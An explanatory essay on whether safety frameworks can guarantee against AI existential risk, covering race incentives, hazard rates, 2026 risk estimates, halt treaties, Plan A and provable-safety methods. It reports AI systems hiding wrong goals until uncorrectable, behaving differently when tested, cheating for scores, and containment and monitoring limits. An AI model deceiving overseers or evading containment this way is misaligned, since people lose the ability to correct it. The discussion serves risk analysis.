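# Can Any Framework Prevent All Existential Risk from Advanced AI, or Only Change Incentives at the Margin?

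## What a guarantee, a residual risk and an incentive are

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the chance that advanced AI causes human extinction or permanently and drastically reduces humanity's future prospects. Researchers, companies and governments have proposed many ways of controlling this risk, including technical methods for making AI systems do what people intend, safety policies inside companies, national laws and agreements between states. Here, "framework" means any of these, alone or in combination. Some frameworks aim to guarantee that the catastrophe cannot happen, while others aim only to make it less likely, often by changing what developers, states or the AI systems themselves stand to gain. People who work on the problem disagree about whether a guarantee is possible and whether anything short of one is worth having, partly because a few terms are used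 loosely.

An existential catastrophe is a disaster from which humanity never recovers. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) uses "catastrophic" for events that affect roughly a tenth of the world's population but that humanity can eventually recover from, such as the Black Death, which killed a third of Europe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes three existential outcomes: the death of every human being, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment, in which people live on, perhaps comfortably, but have lost any real say over civilisation's future and any means of regaining it. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that extinction takes more explaining than disaster does. People live all over the world in very different conditions, and a financial collapse or a regional war does not by itself kill all of them, so an argument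 for extinction has to show why nobody could stop the process, adapt to it or survive it.

### Routes to catastrophe

One source of existential risk is misalignment, the failure to make an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Grey and Segerie describe systems that follow their instructions literally but defeat the purpose, and systems that behave well in training but pursue other goals once they are capable enough. Neither behavior requires the system to be hostile or conscious.

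In deliberate misuse, the system may work as designed, and the harm comes from a person who wants to create a new pathogen or attack power grids. A related danger is that a small group that controls very capable AI, such as a government, company or faction, could use it to seize power and set up a regime that nobody can remove.

People can gradually lose influence to AI without any attacker. David Krueger, who runs the nonprofit Evitable, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) that as AI automates more of the economy, "we are handing over more and more power to it." People may keep the right to overrule or replace the systems they rely on, so delegation alone is not a catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki consider the process existential only when people have no realistic way to reverse it.

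A framework may close one of these routes and leave the others open. For example, a method that made every AI system obey its operator perfectly would eliminate misalignment, but an operator could still ask for a pathogen, and one who wanted to stage a coup would have a more reliable tool.

Some evidence suggests that experts expect this kind of unevenness. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, a survey in several anonymous rounds in which participants read each other's reasons and revise their answers. The 272 experts judged 24 risks over the five years to 2030, first assuming business as usual and then assuming that companies and governments make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce them. With those efforts, the mean probability of a catastrophe fell by 8 percentage points, to 9%, for misalignment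 and from 18% to 11% for the concentration of power. None of the 24 risks fell below 5%. "Catastrophe" in this study means, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, which is far short of existential, and different experts may have had different efforts in mind. The levels are therefore of little use here, but the pattern is relevant because the experts expected the same general effort to leave a good deal of risk on every route.

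### Four strengths of claim

A guarantee is an assurance that a stated harm cannot happen, or that its probability lies below a stated bound, given stated assumptions. Residual risk is what remains after people have applied a framework as intended. A partial measure lowers the risk without any claim to remove it. With these terms in hand, one can separate four claims that people often run together when they say that a framework "works":

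- the risk is zero;
- the risk is below a stated bound, say one in a million per year;
- the risk is much lower than it would otherwise have been;
- the risk is slightly lower than it would otherwise have been.

A guarantee is a claim that risk is zero or within a stated bound. Zero risk is very hard to defend for anything that acts in the physical world, because the claim must cover events that nobody thought to list. Engineers usually aim for a bound instead. Stuart Russell, a professor of AI, applies this standard in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, where he says that companies must make AI systems "millions of times safer" to reach the levels of risk that people accept from nuclear reactors or asteroid strikes. If the chance of catastrophe started at 10%, a millionfold improvement would reduce it to one in ten million.

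Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, makes a weaker kind of claim. According to Transformer, he has written that political will for international coordination and heavy investment in safety work could bring existential risk from misalignment down to 7%. He offers no proof or bound, but a fall to 7% from a high starting point would still be a very large reduction.

A measure that cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 10% guarantees nothing, and the residual risk is still far above what any regulator would tolerate in an aircraft or a power station. But it raises humanity's chance of avoiding catastrophe from 25% to 90%. A measure that cuts the risk from 75% to 74% also guarantees nothing, but dismissing both measures for that reason ignores a difference of 64 percentage points in residual risk. A guarantee can also leave a large residual risk. Proof that the risk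 is below 40% would be a guarantee, even though the risk could still be almost 40%.

Economists say that a policy works at the margin when it changes what people do by changing what they gain or lose from doing a bit more or a bit less of something. The effect may be small or enormous, even though "marginal" means negligible in ordinary speech.

The definition of residual risk also includes the words "as intended", so it leaves out the risk that developers don't adopt a safety method at all. Suppose a method would reduce a 40% risk to 1%, and there is an even chance that developers adopt it. The overall risk is then the average of the two, 20.5%. Almost all of it comes from the possibility that nobody uses the method, which depends on incentives.

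### Incentives

An incentive is anything that makes one action more rewarding than another for whoever is choosing. The standard worry about AI developers is that each has an incentive to go faster than any of them wants the group to go.

In an example with invented numbers, two developers, A and B, compete for a market worth 100 units. Each can either pace, developing capabilities slowly enough for safety work to keep up, or race, developing them as fast as possible. If both make the same choice, they split the market evenly. If only one races, it gets 80 units and the other gets 20. The risk of catastrophe is 5% if both pace, 15% if one races and 30% if both race. If a catastrophe happens, both get nothing, so each developer's expected payoff is its share of the market multiplied by the chance that no catastrophe happens.

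| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | A 47.5, B 47.5 (risk 5%) | A 17, B 68 (risk 15%) |
| **A races** | A 68, B 17 (risk 15%) | A 35, B 35 (risk 30%) |

Both developers prefer the top left cell, where both pace, to the bottom right one, where both race. But if B paces, A gets 68 by racing and 47.5 by pacing, and if B races, A gets 35 by racing and 17 by pacing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both race and end up with 35 each and six times the risk. When A speeds up, it bears some of the added danger, since a catastrophe would wipe out its own winnings too. The rest falls on B and on everyone else alive, who do not appear in the table. The hazard externality is the part of the danger that A does not count because it falls on others.

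Now add a fine of 21 units for racing. A lone racer gets 47 and would have done better by pacing; a developer facing a racer gets 14 by racing and 17 by pacing. Both now pace, and the risk drops from 30% to 5%. Nobody has guaranteed anything, and the effect is not small. (Whether real races have payoffs like these is a matter for the formal race models.)

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said his former colleagues "are locked in a race to get there first", according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. Saeri and colleagues call this race a collective-action problem, because a developer that slows down loses ground to competitors while the benefit goes to society at large.

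Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, holds companies more responsible. Glavred's *Угроза полного уничтожения человечества* reports that he accepts that market forces push laboratories towards speed. But he also told Reuters that firms overestimate how far this is purely a coordination problem and that they could stop unilaterally, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. The example can accommodate his view if we change its assumption that a catastrophe is no worse for a developer than going out of business. A developer that instead counts a catastrophe as a loss of more than 205 units, about twice the value of the whole market, does better by pacing whatever its rival does. So the dilemma depends partly on how much the people in charge care about a catastrophe and whether they believe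 it could happen.

States face a similar choice, but they compete for military and economic advantage rather than market share. When the heads of several AI companies backed a proposal in September 2026 to pace development, President Trump rejected it because it risked giving up the American lead to China, according to GZERO Media.

Incentives work differently for AI systems than for companies. A fine or a law works on a company because its managers want profits and fear courts. For an AI system, an incentive is whatever makes one action serve its objective better than another, and that objective comes from training, so developers cannot simply look it up. Sienicki and Sienicki explain that many different objectives could lead to the same troublesome behaviour because extra resources, continued operation and more freedom of action help with almost any task. A system may therefore pursue them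 as means even if it does not value them as ends. They add that this does not mean every capable system seeks power. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argues that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat to get them, and that penalties sometimes teach them to cheat more cleverly.

Either kind of incentive can be a problem without the other. Developers who have all agreed to pace their work may still build a system that gains by deceiving them. A developer that is racing can also release a system too early, even if the system has no motive to deceive.

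### The hazard rate

A probability of catastrophe means little without a period attached, and the hazard rate supplies a way to keep track of time. It is the probability per unit of time that a catastrophe occurs, given that it has not occurred yet. Cut the years ahead into short steps of length Δt. If the hazard rate is *h*, the chance of getting safely through one step is about 1 − *h*Δt, and the chance of getting through all of them is the product of these terms. As the steps shrink, the product approaches exp(−*H*), where *H*, the accumulated hazard, is the rate added up over the whole period. Hence:

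probability of catastrophe = 1 − exp(−accumulated hazard)

With a constant hazard rate of 2% a year for 50 years, the accumulated hazard is 0.02 × 50 = 1, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − exp(−1), or 63%. The probability is below 100% because each year's hazard applies only if the world has avoided catastrophe until then. Halving the rate lowers the probability to 39%. The cut in probability from 75% to 10% corresponds to reducing the accumulated hazard from 1.39 to 0.105, a factor of about 13.

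The rates for separate routes add up. If misalignment accounts for half of the 2% annual risk, a perfect technical fix for it leaves 1% a year from the other routes, or 39% over 50 years, provided the fix does not change their rates. How a small rate builds up over long periods is a separate dispute.

### Estimates in 2026

Published estimates of the total risk differ widely, and they often refer to different events. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) puts the chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%, and says that what people do in the next two to ten years will settle the outcome. CBS News reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years, assuming no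 regulation or coordinated slowdown, a figure repeated in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). Expressed as constant hazard rates, Hubinger's 10% is about 1% a year and Williams's 70% is about 40% a year. Irving's figure cannot be converted because he gives no date for the deaths.

Christiano estimates the risk of AI takeover rather than extinction. He thinks that if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could, there would be a roughly 50% chance of AI systems taking control from humans. He hopes the actual odds are better, because he does not expect developers to take the very fastest path.

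Other estimates are much lower. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his own estimate of extinction from 40–50% to 5–8% in January 2026, according to Transformer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked a panel of experts about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. If AI progress up to 2030 is rapid, the median expert puts the chance at 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. If progress is slow, the figures are 0.08%, 1% and 2%. The gap between this panel and Hubinger is wider than the percentages suggest, because killing a tenth of humanity is far easier than killing everyone. GZERO Media expects AI to cause crises but not the end of civilisation, and notes that companies preparing to go public gain from making their products sound all-powerful.

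The research group AI Impacts surveyed the broadest sample, made up of published AI researchers, in December 2024 and released the results in September 2026. The question covered human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, with no deadline. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports a median answer of 10% and a mean of 18.3%. The middle half of the answers ranged from 1% to 25%, according to Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*. Only about one in ten of the invited researchers replied, and AI Impacts thinks staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented.

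All these figures are judgments, because there is no record of past cases from which to compute a frequency. Christiano says he has no quantitative model behind any of his numbers. *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (International Business Times, 2026) quotes the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton calling 10% within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" while conceding that "nobody knows how to estimate it". Glavred reports that Irving chose 50% because, after years of thought, he could say only that the risk lay between 10% and 90%, and he decided that the honest thing was to take the middle.

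## The case for a halt or a verified slowdown

Some of the people who rate the risk highest believe no existing safety method could reduce it enough. They want nobody to build artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all intellectual tasks, until somebody knows how to do it safely. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, made this case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Others would let development continue slowly, as long as rival states can check what the others are doing.

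### Why testing on weak systems may not be enough

MIRI argues first that AI will not stop at the human level. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) point to Go, where programs went within a year from never beating the weakest human professionals to never losing to the strongest. They then argue that an artificial superintelligence would very likely pursue goals, that these would very likely be the wrong ones, and that the result would be lethal.

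One might answer that developers will notice wrong goals and correct them. Engineers make most technologies safe in this way: they build something, watch it fail and fix it. Yudkowsky and Soares reply to this hope in *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?*, on the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Researchers can experiment safely only on AIs that are too weak to take control.
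2. At some level of ability, an AI becomes a point of no return. If it turns out to have the wrong goals, people cannot correct the mistake.
3. The first AIs at that level will differ from the weaker ones in many ways that matter for safety.
4. Methods that researchers developed on weak AIs must therefore work the first time on strong ones, in conditions that nobody has been able to test.
5. Even a mature science would struggle to allow for all the differences in advance, and AI is far from mature. Developers grow their models through training and cannot read the goals inside them.

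The argument does not depend on fast progress. Extra years of practice on weak systems would help with many details, but developers would still have to take the step from weak systems to strong ones.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who wants a slowdown rather than a full stop, describes one such difference in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (July 2026). A sufficiently clever AI with the wrong goals may realise that its developers would correct it, and hide those goals until it no longer needs to. A weak AI cannot do this, so researchers may learn little about clever AIs from a test that works on weak ones.

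Yudkowsky and Soares reject the common hope that a mostly aligned AI would produce a mostly good outcome, because an AI can act nicely 95% of the time for reasons that have little to do with caring about people. An employee who is honest whenever an auditor is in the building will have an excellent record if the auditor comes on 95 days out of 100, but the employer can't learn from that record how the employee behaves on the other five. Similarly, an ASI's good record wouldn't show how it will act once humans can no longer stop it, which is when its behavior matters most.

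They concede that alignment need not be perfect. In principle, designers who understood an AI well enough could build it to turn out well despite some errors. So they object to imperfect alignment by people who don't know which errors are harmless, but they don't demand zero risk.

The strength of the argument depends on the third step. If some AIs are capable enough to teach researchers about superintelligence but still weak enough to contain, then the jump into untested conditions is smaller than Yudkowsky and Soares think. They show that tests on weak systems cannot settle the matter, but their claim that failure is nearly certain rests on their judgment that the field is still at the stage of alchemy. The case for a halt does not require near-certainty, however. Their colleagues at MIRI argue that a 10% chance of extinction would justify one, since governments already strictly control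 risks, such as those from nuclear power, that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people.

### MIRI's draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues on MIRI's governance team, proposes a halt under a treaty led by the United States and China, which they expect nearly all other states to join. They think stopping alone would achieve little. They estimate that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused, the next competitor would catch up within a couple of years.

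The treaty limits how many arithmetic operations, or FLOP, a developer may use to train a model:

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10²⁴ | Prohibited |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Fewer than 10²² | Allowed without approval |

The upper limit is low. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, both released in 2025, took roughly 4 and 5 times 10²⁴ operations to train. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious limit because nobody knows how much training produces dangerous abilities. People could keep using existing models, and the treaty exempts narrow applications such as self-driving cars.

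Inspectors would enforce the limit by tracking chips, because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised ones. Nobody could keep outside a monitored site more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips provide (about $500,000 worth in 2025). Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips through sales records, electricity use and whistleblowers. Inspectors would then have continuing physical access to the chips to check whether the owners were training new models or only running old ones.

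The treaty also bans some research, since better training methods can make up for fewer chips. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this work, which makes it feasible to interview them and to protect whistleblowers. Inspectors would also check that medium-sized training runs use only approved methods, because an unfamiliar algorithm would be a sign of forbidden research. It is still hard to say where the ban begins. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), a later paper by the same team, lets the parties decide which research to restrict and covers only how to check compliance.

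If a country openly refused, the coalition would start with export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. If those failed, it would turn to diplomacy and sanctions, and then to any other means its members have to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the project. The halt could last for decades. Conditions for lifting it might include strong controls on misuse and a research field with a years-long record of solving alignment problems.

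Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under such a treaty the world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections could leak secrets, and industry and financial markets would bear large costs. They also say that the political will for the treaty does not exist, so they propose to build up to it in stages, starting with transparency. They do not promise that it would hold once in force, since world leaders might suspect a covert project and have to choose between tolerating that risk and abandoning the treaty to build ASI themselves.

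### Secret projects and better algorithms

The most common objection to any halt is that somebody would cheat. Supporters reply that frontier training is hard to hide. Some of the more than two dozen researchers who proposed a "hardwired pause" in October 2026 make this argument in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*. They grant that inspectors may never find one computer training a small model. But to go significantly beyond current frontier models, an evader would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and would have to convince the world the whole time that they were doing something else.

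Their own design would make cheating harder by having factories stop making chips that can train new models and make "inference-only" chips instead, which run existing models efficiently but are of no practical use for training. William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, two members of the group, write in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that this could stop frontier training for perhaps ten years. A few suppliers control the whole chip supply chain, including the Dutch firm ASML, which is the only source of the most advanced lithography machines.

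Better algorithms are a more serious problem, because they reduce the number of chips a cheater needs. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take fewer than 10²² in a little over four years, and anyone could train it without permission. The chip limit would also become less effective. If one H100 performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 of them need about two years to perform 10²⁴. After three years of progress at the historical rate, the same 16 chips could produce an equally capable model in under four weeks.

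Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about 7 according to the same estimate, which amounts to nearly two years of ordinary progress. A completely different approach to AI might need very few chips.

This is why Scher and colleagues want to restrict research even though they dislike doing so. But a ban on research is harder to verify than a ban on data centres, because chips draw power and come from known factories, whereas a few people can work out an idea in private. The hardwired pause has the same limit. Its supporters say that it could last a decade or more, depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient. A halt on hardware alone therefore works for a limited time, and how long depends on research that inspectors may not see.

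### AI 2040: Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's group, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a recommendation to governments written as a year-by-year story. (Greenblatt's lettered plans are a separate scheme.) In the story, the United States and China agree to prevent a runaway "intelligence explosion", in which AIs do the research that produces ever better AIs, and superintelligence then arrives in 2040 rather than 2030.

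Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, explains the mechanism in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The two countries would take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones, and move the chips to licensed data centres, where each side's auditors could see what the other was doing. They would then raise a shared limit on AI capabilities. In the mid-2030s, they would stop raising it when AIs were about as capable as the best human experts, and set vast numbers of those AIs to work on alignment.

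The plan has other rules to keep the deal stable. AI companies must publish how they train their models, although conversations with customers stay private. Companies in several countries are allowed to catch up with the frontier, so that no single project has an overwhelming lead. Progress must be reversible, because by the time a deal collapsed the world would have far more computing power than when the deal began, and a new race would be faster than the old one. Each side could hold a kill switch for data centres that the other builds after the deal, or they could put new data centres in third countries, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where a rival could destroy them without killing anyone.

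Under the plan, the two governments could find an estimated 98.5% of existing chips. Scher and colleagues warn that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. If a country had ten million chips, the missing 1.5% would be 150,000. The plan's answer, as Astral Codex Ten presents it, is that a covert project of this size would need more than ten years to reach an intelligence explosion. That gives the open projects time to finish first, but it also sets a deadline for them.

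Alexander sees other reasons not to wait too long. Arms agreements tend not to last. The nuclear deal with Iran held for barely two years, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired in 2026. Better chips and algorithms may also one day let a university laboratory train a dangerous AI, and inspectors could not then check everyone.

MIRI and Plan A disagree most sharply about using AIs to solve alignment. Kokotajlo doubts that a decade would be enough for human researchers alone, but thinks a billion trustworthy AI researchers working at a hundred times human speed might succeed within a few years. Until people can trust the AIs, Plan A would keep them in sealed data centres with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades, and AIs from other companies would watch for suspicious behaviour. Plan A accepts that this containment would not work on a superintelligence.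 Scher and colleagues reply that early AIs may be too weak to solve the problem, while stronger ones are more dangerous to use. They also doubt that developers could align such AIs or get useful work out of misaligned ones. Plan A would bring more researchers to the problem and give them a wider range of systems to test, but they would still have to get it right the first time.

Some supporters of a longer stop want to use the time to make people more intelligent, so that they can work on the problem more effectively. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, one of the plan's authors replied that a large increase in intelligence across the whole population would be very unlikely even 60 years from now.

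A commenter there returned to the problem of algorithms, warning that if companies have to publish their methods, somebody may discover and spread one that makes superintelligence possible on modest hardware, which would make the data centre rules useless. The commenter would instead restrict what AI researchers may tell each other, as governments already do with research on nuclear weapons. Defenders answered that the plan does try to slow algorithmic progress. They added that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge whether an AI is safe, and that if only the American and Chinese governments knew of such a method, each could use it without the other noticing. Both sides have a point. The plan does make one part of the danger worse, because it holds algorithms back while computing power keeps growing, and a breakthrough that slipped through would then have more hardware to run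 on.

The authors do not expect governments to follow their advice. The 80,000 Hours summary of the Kokotajlo interview gives a 5–20% probability that Plan A or something like it happens. Even if it does, Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15%. 80,000 Hours compares this to "playing Russian roulette with everyone", and one bullet in a six-chamber revolver gives odds of about 17%.

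The 15% is the risk that would remain if governments adopted Plan A. Kokotajlo thinks humans would more likely than not lose control under present race conditions. If we take the risk without Plan A to be 60%, a 20% chance of adoption brings the overall risk down only to 51%, and a 5% chance to about 58%.

MIRI would try to lower the residual risk by keeping the halt in place until the evidence for safety is strong. But its halt might have to last longer, leaving more chances for cheating and political collapse. The AI Futures Project treats the choice as open. Its scenario includes a "Plan S" for shutting everything down, which one of its authors said "might even be better than Plan A".

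### Concentrated power and the cost of waiting

A system that tracks chips, inspects data centres and interviews scientists would give governments powers that they could abuse. Scher and colleagues admit this but think the present course is worse. If a private company builds an ASI that obeys it, control over the most powerful technology in history might rest with one to ten people. They suggest that shared international control, narrow legal powers and transparency would limit abuse under the treaty.

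Plan A tries to avoid a monopoly by letting several companies and countries reach the same level. It ends around 2040 with governments giving AIs the final say over matters such as launching nuclear weapons, once researchers are very certain that the AIs are aligned. Humans keep control of ordinary policy. This transfer of power is meant to prevent coups and wars, but a mistake about alignment at that stage could be impossible to undo.

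Waiting would also lead to more deaths if a safe ASI could cure diseases and slow ageing. About 60 million people die each year, a little under 1% of everyone alive. Suppose a safe ASI would prevent all these deaths, an assumption very favourable to speed. A ten-year delay would then result in the deaths of 7–8% of the people now living. On this count, and ignoring future generations, the delay is worth it if it lowers the probability of extinction by more than about 8 percentage points. Kokotajlo's estimates easily meet this test. But if the risk without a delay were only 5%, no ten-year halt could meet it, because a halt could lower the risk by at most 5 points. Counting future generations strengthens the case for caution, since extinction would prevent them from ever existing, while a delay would only postpone the benefits they receive from ASI.

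That last point assumes that the delay ends. The pseudonymous wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, argues that it might not. On this view, AI has advanced quickly because of heavy investment, and investors are easily frightened. A pause would probably turn into an "AI winter", a long period without funding, after which development would be hard to restart. wolajacy considers never building superintelligence worse than a moderate existential risk, because without it everyone now alive will eventually die.

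The researcher Katja Grace (2026) had taken the opposite view three weeks earlier in *Live disagreements with people around me*. She thinks the danger of stopping AI too much is tiny compared with the danger of stopping it too little. She argues that a halt is unlikely to last for an extremely long time, because people won't forget about AI if it is as valuable as its supporters believe. She compares the worry to that of a person on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames for fear of never being warm again, although she allows that she may be missing something. She seems right that a halt is unlikely to be permanent. The investment argument gives a reason to expect a slow restart, but chips would keep getting cheaper and the benefits would still attract people. Her reply is less complete on what a halt would sacrifice, because even a temporary delay can sacrifice too much for someone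 who thinks the risk is low.

Supporters of a halt also disagree about whether one country should go first. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, favours pacing but calls a pause infeasible and undesirable because, he says, authoritarian states must not build AI first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, replies that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so it probably requires an international deal. He wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the offer of a deal is serious. If China still insisted on racing, development would resume as slowly as the competition allowed. Kokotajlo adds that Chinese companies build largely on American progress, so an American slowdown would slow them too.

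Alexander supports a global deal but opposes a campaign for careful companies and countries to stop regardless of what their rivals do. As Zvi Mowshowitz summarises the objection in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, a global deal will probably fail, and survival would then depend on having people who take alignment seriously inside the companies still racing. If those people have quit, the world is worse off. Mowshowitz disagrees, and thinks anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue.

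All these plans also need to start early enough. Scher and colleagues want the halt to come before anyone trains a dangerous system, because inspectors would otherwise have to control how people use existing AIs as well as how they train new ones. In Plan A, the American president faces the decision in 2028 or 2029. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #194* that by November 2026, Kokotajlo's own baseline scenario had the intelligence explosion happening in 2027.

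## The case for proving safety, and the limits of proof

If governments stopped AI development until it was safe, they would need a way to tell when to let it resume. The most demanding option is to require proof that a system is safe. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a research programme that aims to supply such proof. The group of seventeen includes Russell and Yoshua Bengio, a founder of modern machine learning, and wants developers of dangerous AI to meet standards at least as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear power plants.

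They argue that testing alone cannot meet such a standard. Tests can find failures but cannot show that none remain. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before releasing it, but users found ways around its precautions within a day. A system's good record also applies only to the conditions it has operated in. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a mistake, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles, but that rate may rise once other drivers get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them. And a system that can recognise a test may behave differently during it.

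### A world model, a specification and a verifier

In this scheme, engineers need three components to give an AI system a quantitative guarantee. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world, including what the engineers are unsure about. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces either a proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right, or an upper bound on the probability that it does not.

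An invented example shows how the parts fit together. A neural network controls the inlet of a water tank 100 centimetres deep. Once a minute it reads the level in whole centimetres and adds between 0 and 10 centimetres of water.

- World model: the sensor is accurate, a drain removes between 0 and 3 centimetres each minute, and nothing else changes the level.
- Specification: the level never exceeds 100.
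- Verifier: a program that runs the network on all 101 possible readings and checks each time that the reading plus the added water is at most 100, in case the drain removes nothing.

If all 101 checks succeed, the tank never overflows, because a tank that starts at or below 100 is still at or below 100 a minute later, and the same reasoning applies to every minute after that. Nobody has to understand how the network works. Suppose the network fails one check because it adds 5 centimetres at a reading of 97. The engineers can retrain it, or they can install a filter that replaces any unsafe amount with zero. Adding nothing is always safe here, so with the filter in place the tank meets the specification whatever the network does.

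All of this assumes that the world model is right. Dalrymple and colleagues give a bound for when it might not be. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε in each step, a system that is provably safe in the model stays safe in reality for *n* steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If each step is one minute and ε is one in a million, the proof guarantees only a 59% chance that the tank gets through a year, or 525,600 steps, without a flood. To raise that figure to 99.9%, the engineers would have to reduce ε to about two in a billion. The true odds may be better, since not every error in the model leads to a flood, but the proof doesn't guarantee that.

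Larger systems need much more elaborate components. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from a black-box simulator up to models derived from the laws of physics, and specifications from the intuitions of human judges up to a complete account of everything people want. They expect AI to do much of the work. A language model could write the world model as a program that experts then audit, and another AI, trained only on mathematics and computer science, could search for proofs. A few hundred lines of human-written code can check a proof, so nobody would have to trust the AI that found it.

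Some of their applications are modest, such as translating software into a safer programming language with a proof that it still does the same thing, or building DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Chips with a provable location limit or remote off switch would help treaty inspectors. The more ambitious applications are household robots, medical advisers and an AI that designs ways to stabilise the climate.

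One objection to the ambitious applications is that the world is too complicated to model. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit. They also argue that an AI can seriously threaten humanity only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, and that if it can, accurate world models must be possible. This last step does not follow, because an attacker has to predict the results of only one plan, whereas a verifier needs a model that covers every plan the AI might choose. The AI's own understanding may also take a form that people cannot audit.

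They themselves doubt that anyone can model human behaviour both accurately and intelligibly. They suggest that the model could allow for every way a person might react. But then the AI may do only what is safe under all of those reactions, which could leave a system that gives advice with very little it is allowed to say.

The programme could also change incentives. Developers have to pay for careful testing of every new system, which tempts them to cut corners. Once researchers have a good specification and a way to verify systems against it, applying both to the next system should be much cheaper. This would lower the alignment tax. But Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a technical solution is not enough unless developers worldwide adopt it.

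In 2026 the programme's leading advocates disagree about how large the danger is. Russell demands a millionfold improvement in safety, whereas Dalrymple has sharply lowered his estimate of the probability of extinction, though it is still higher than the comparison with aircraft would allow. Newer work on certificates is narrower than the 2024 vision. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) offers certificates for individual steps in software built around a language model, and *CAGE* (2026) covers how single actions by tool-using AI agents are authorised. Neither is meant to certify everything a general-purpose system might do.

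### What Rice's theorem rules out

Some critics think the obstacle is mathematical and that engineering cannot remove it. They start from the halting problem, the task of determining whether a computer program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can do this correctly for every program and input.

Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the result to almost any question about what programs do. If the answer to a yes-or-no question about a program's behaviour is yes for some programs and no for others, no algorithm can answer it correctly for every program. An algorithm can check whether a program is longer than 100 lines, because that depends only on its text, but none can tell for every program whether it will ever output the letter X. "Does this AI ever do anything harmful?" is also a question about behaviour, once somebody has defined harm precisely.

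*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) gives an intuitive version of the proof. If somebody had a perfect verifier of alignment, a programmer could write an AI that runs a copy of the verifier on its own code, then misbehaves if the verdict is "aligned" and behaves well if it is "misaligned". The verifier would be wrong in both cases, so it was not perfect.

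Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, which a journal published in 2021, apply the same kind of reasoning to harm:

1. Suppose a checker can tell, for every program and input, whether running the program will harm humans.
2. Take any program T and input I. T runs in isolation and cannot hurt anyone by itself.
3. Write a new program that runs T on I and, if T ever finishes, does something harmful.
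4. The new program harms people exactly when T halts.
5. The checker would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence could run any program, and conclude that nobody can contain it. They define containment as stopping the machine whenever it would harm people and otherwise letting it act.

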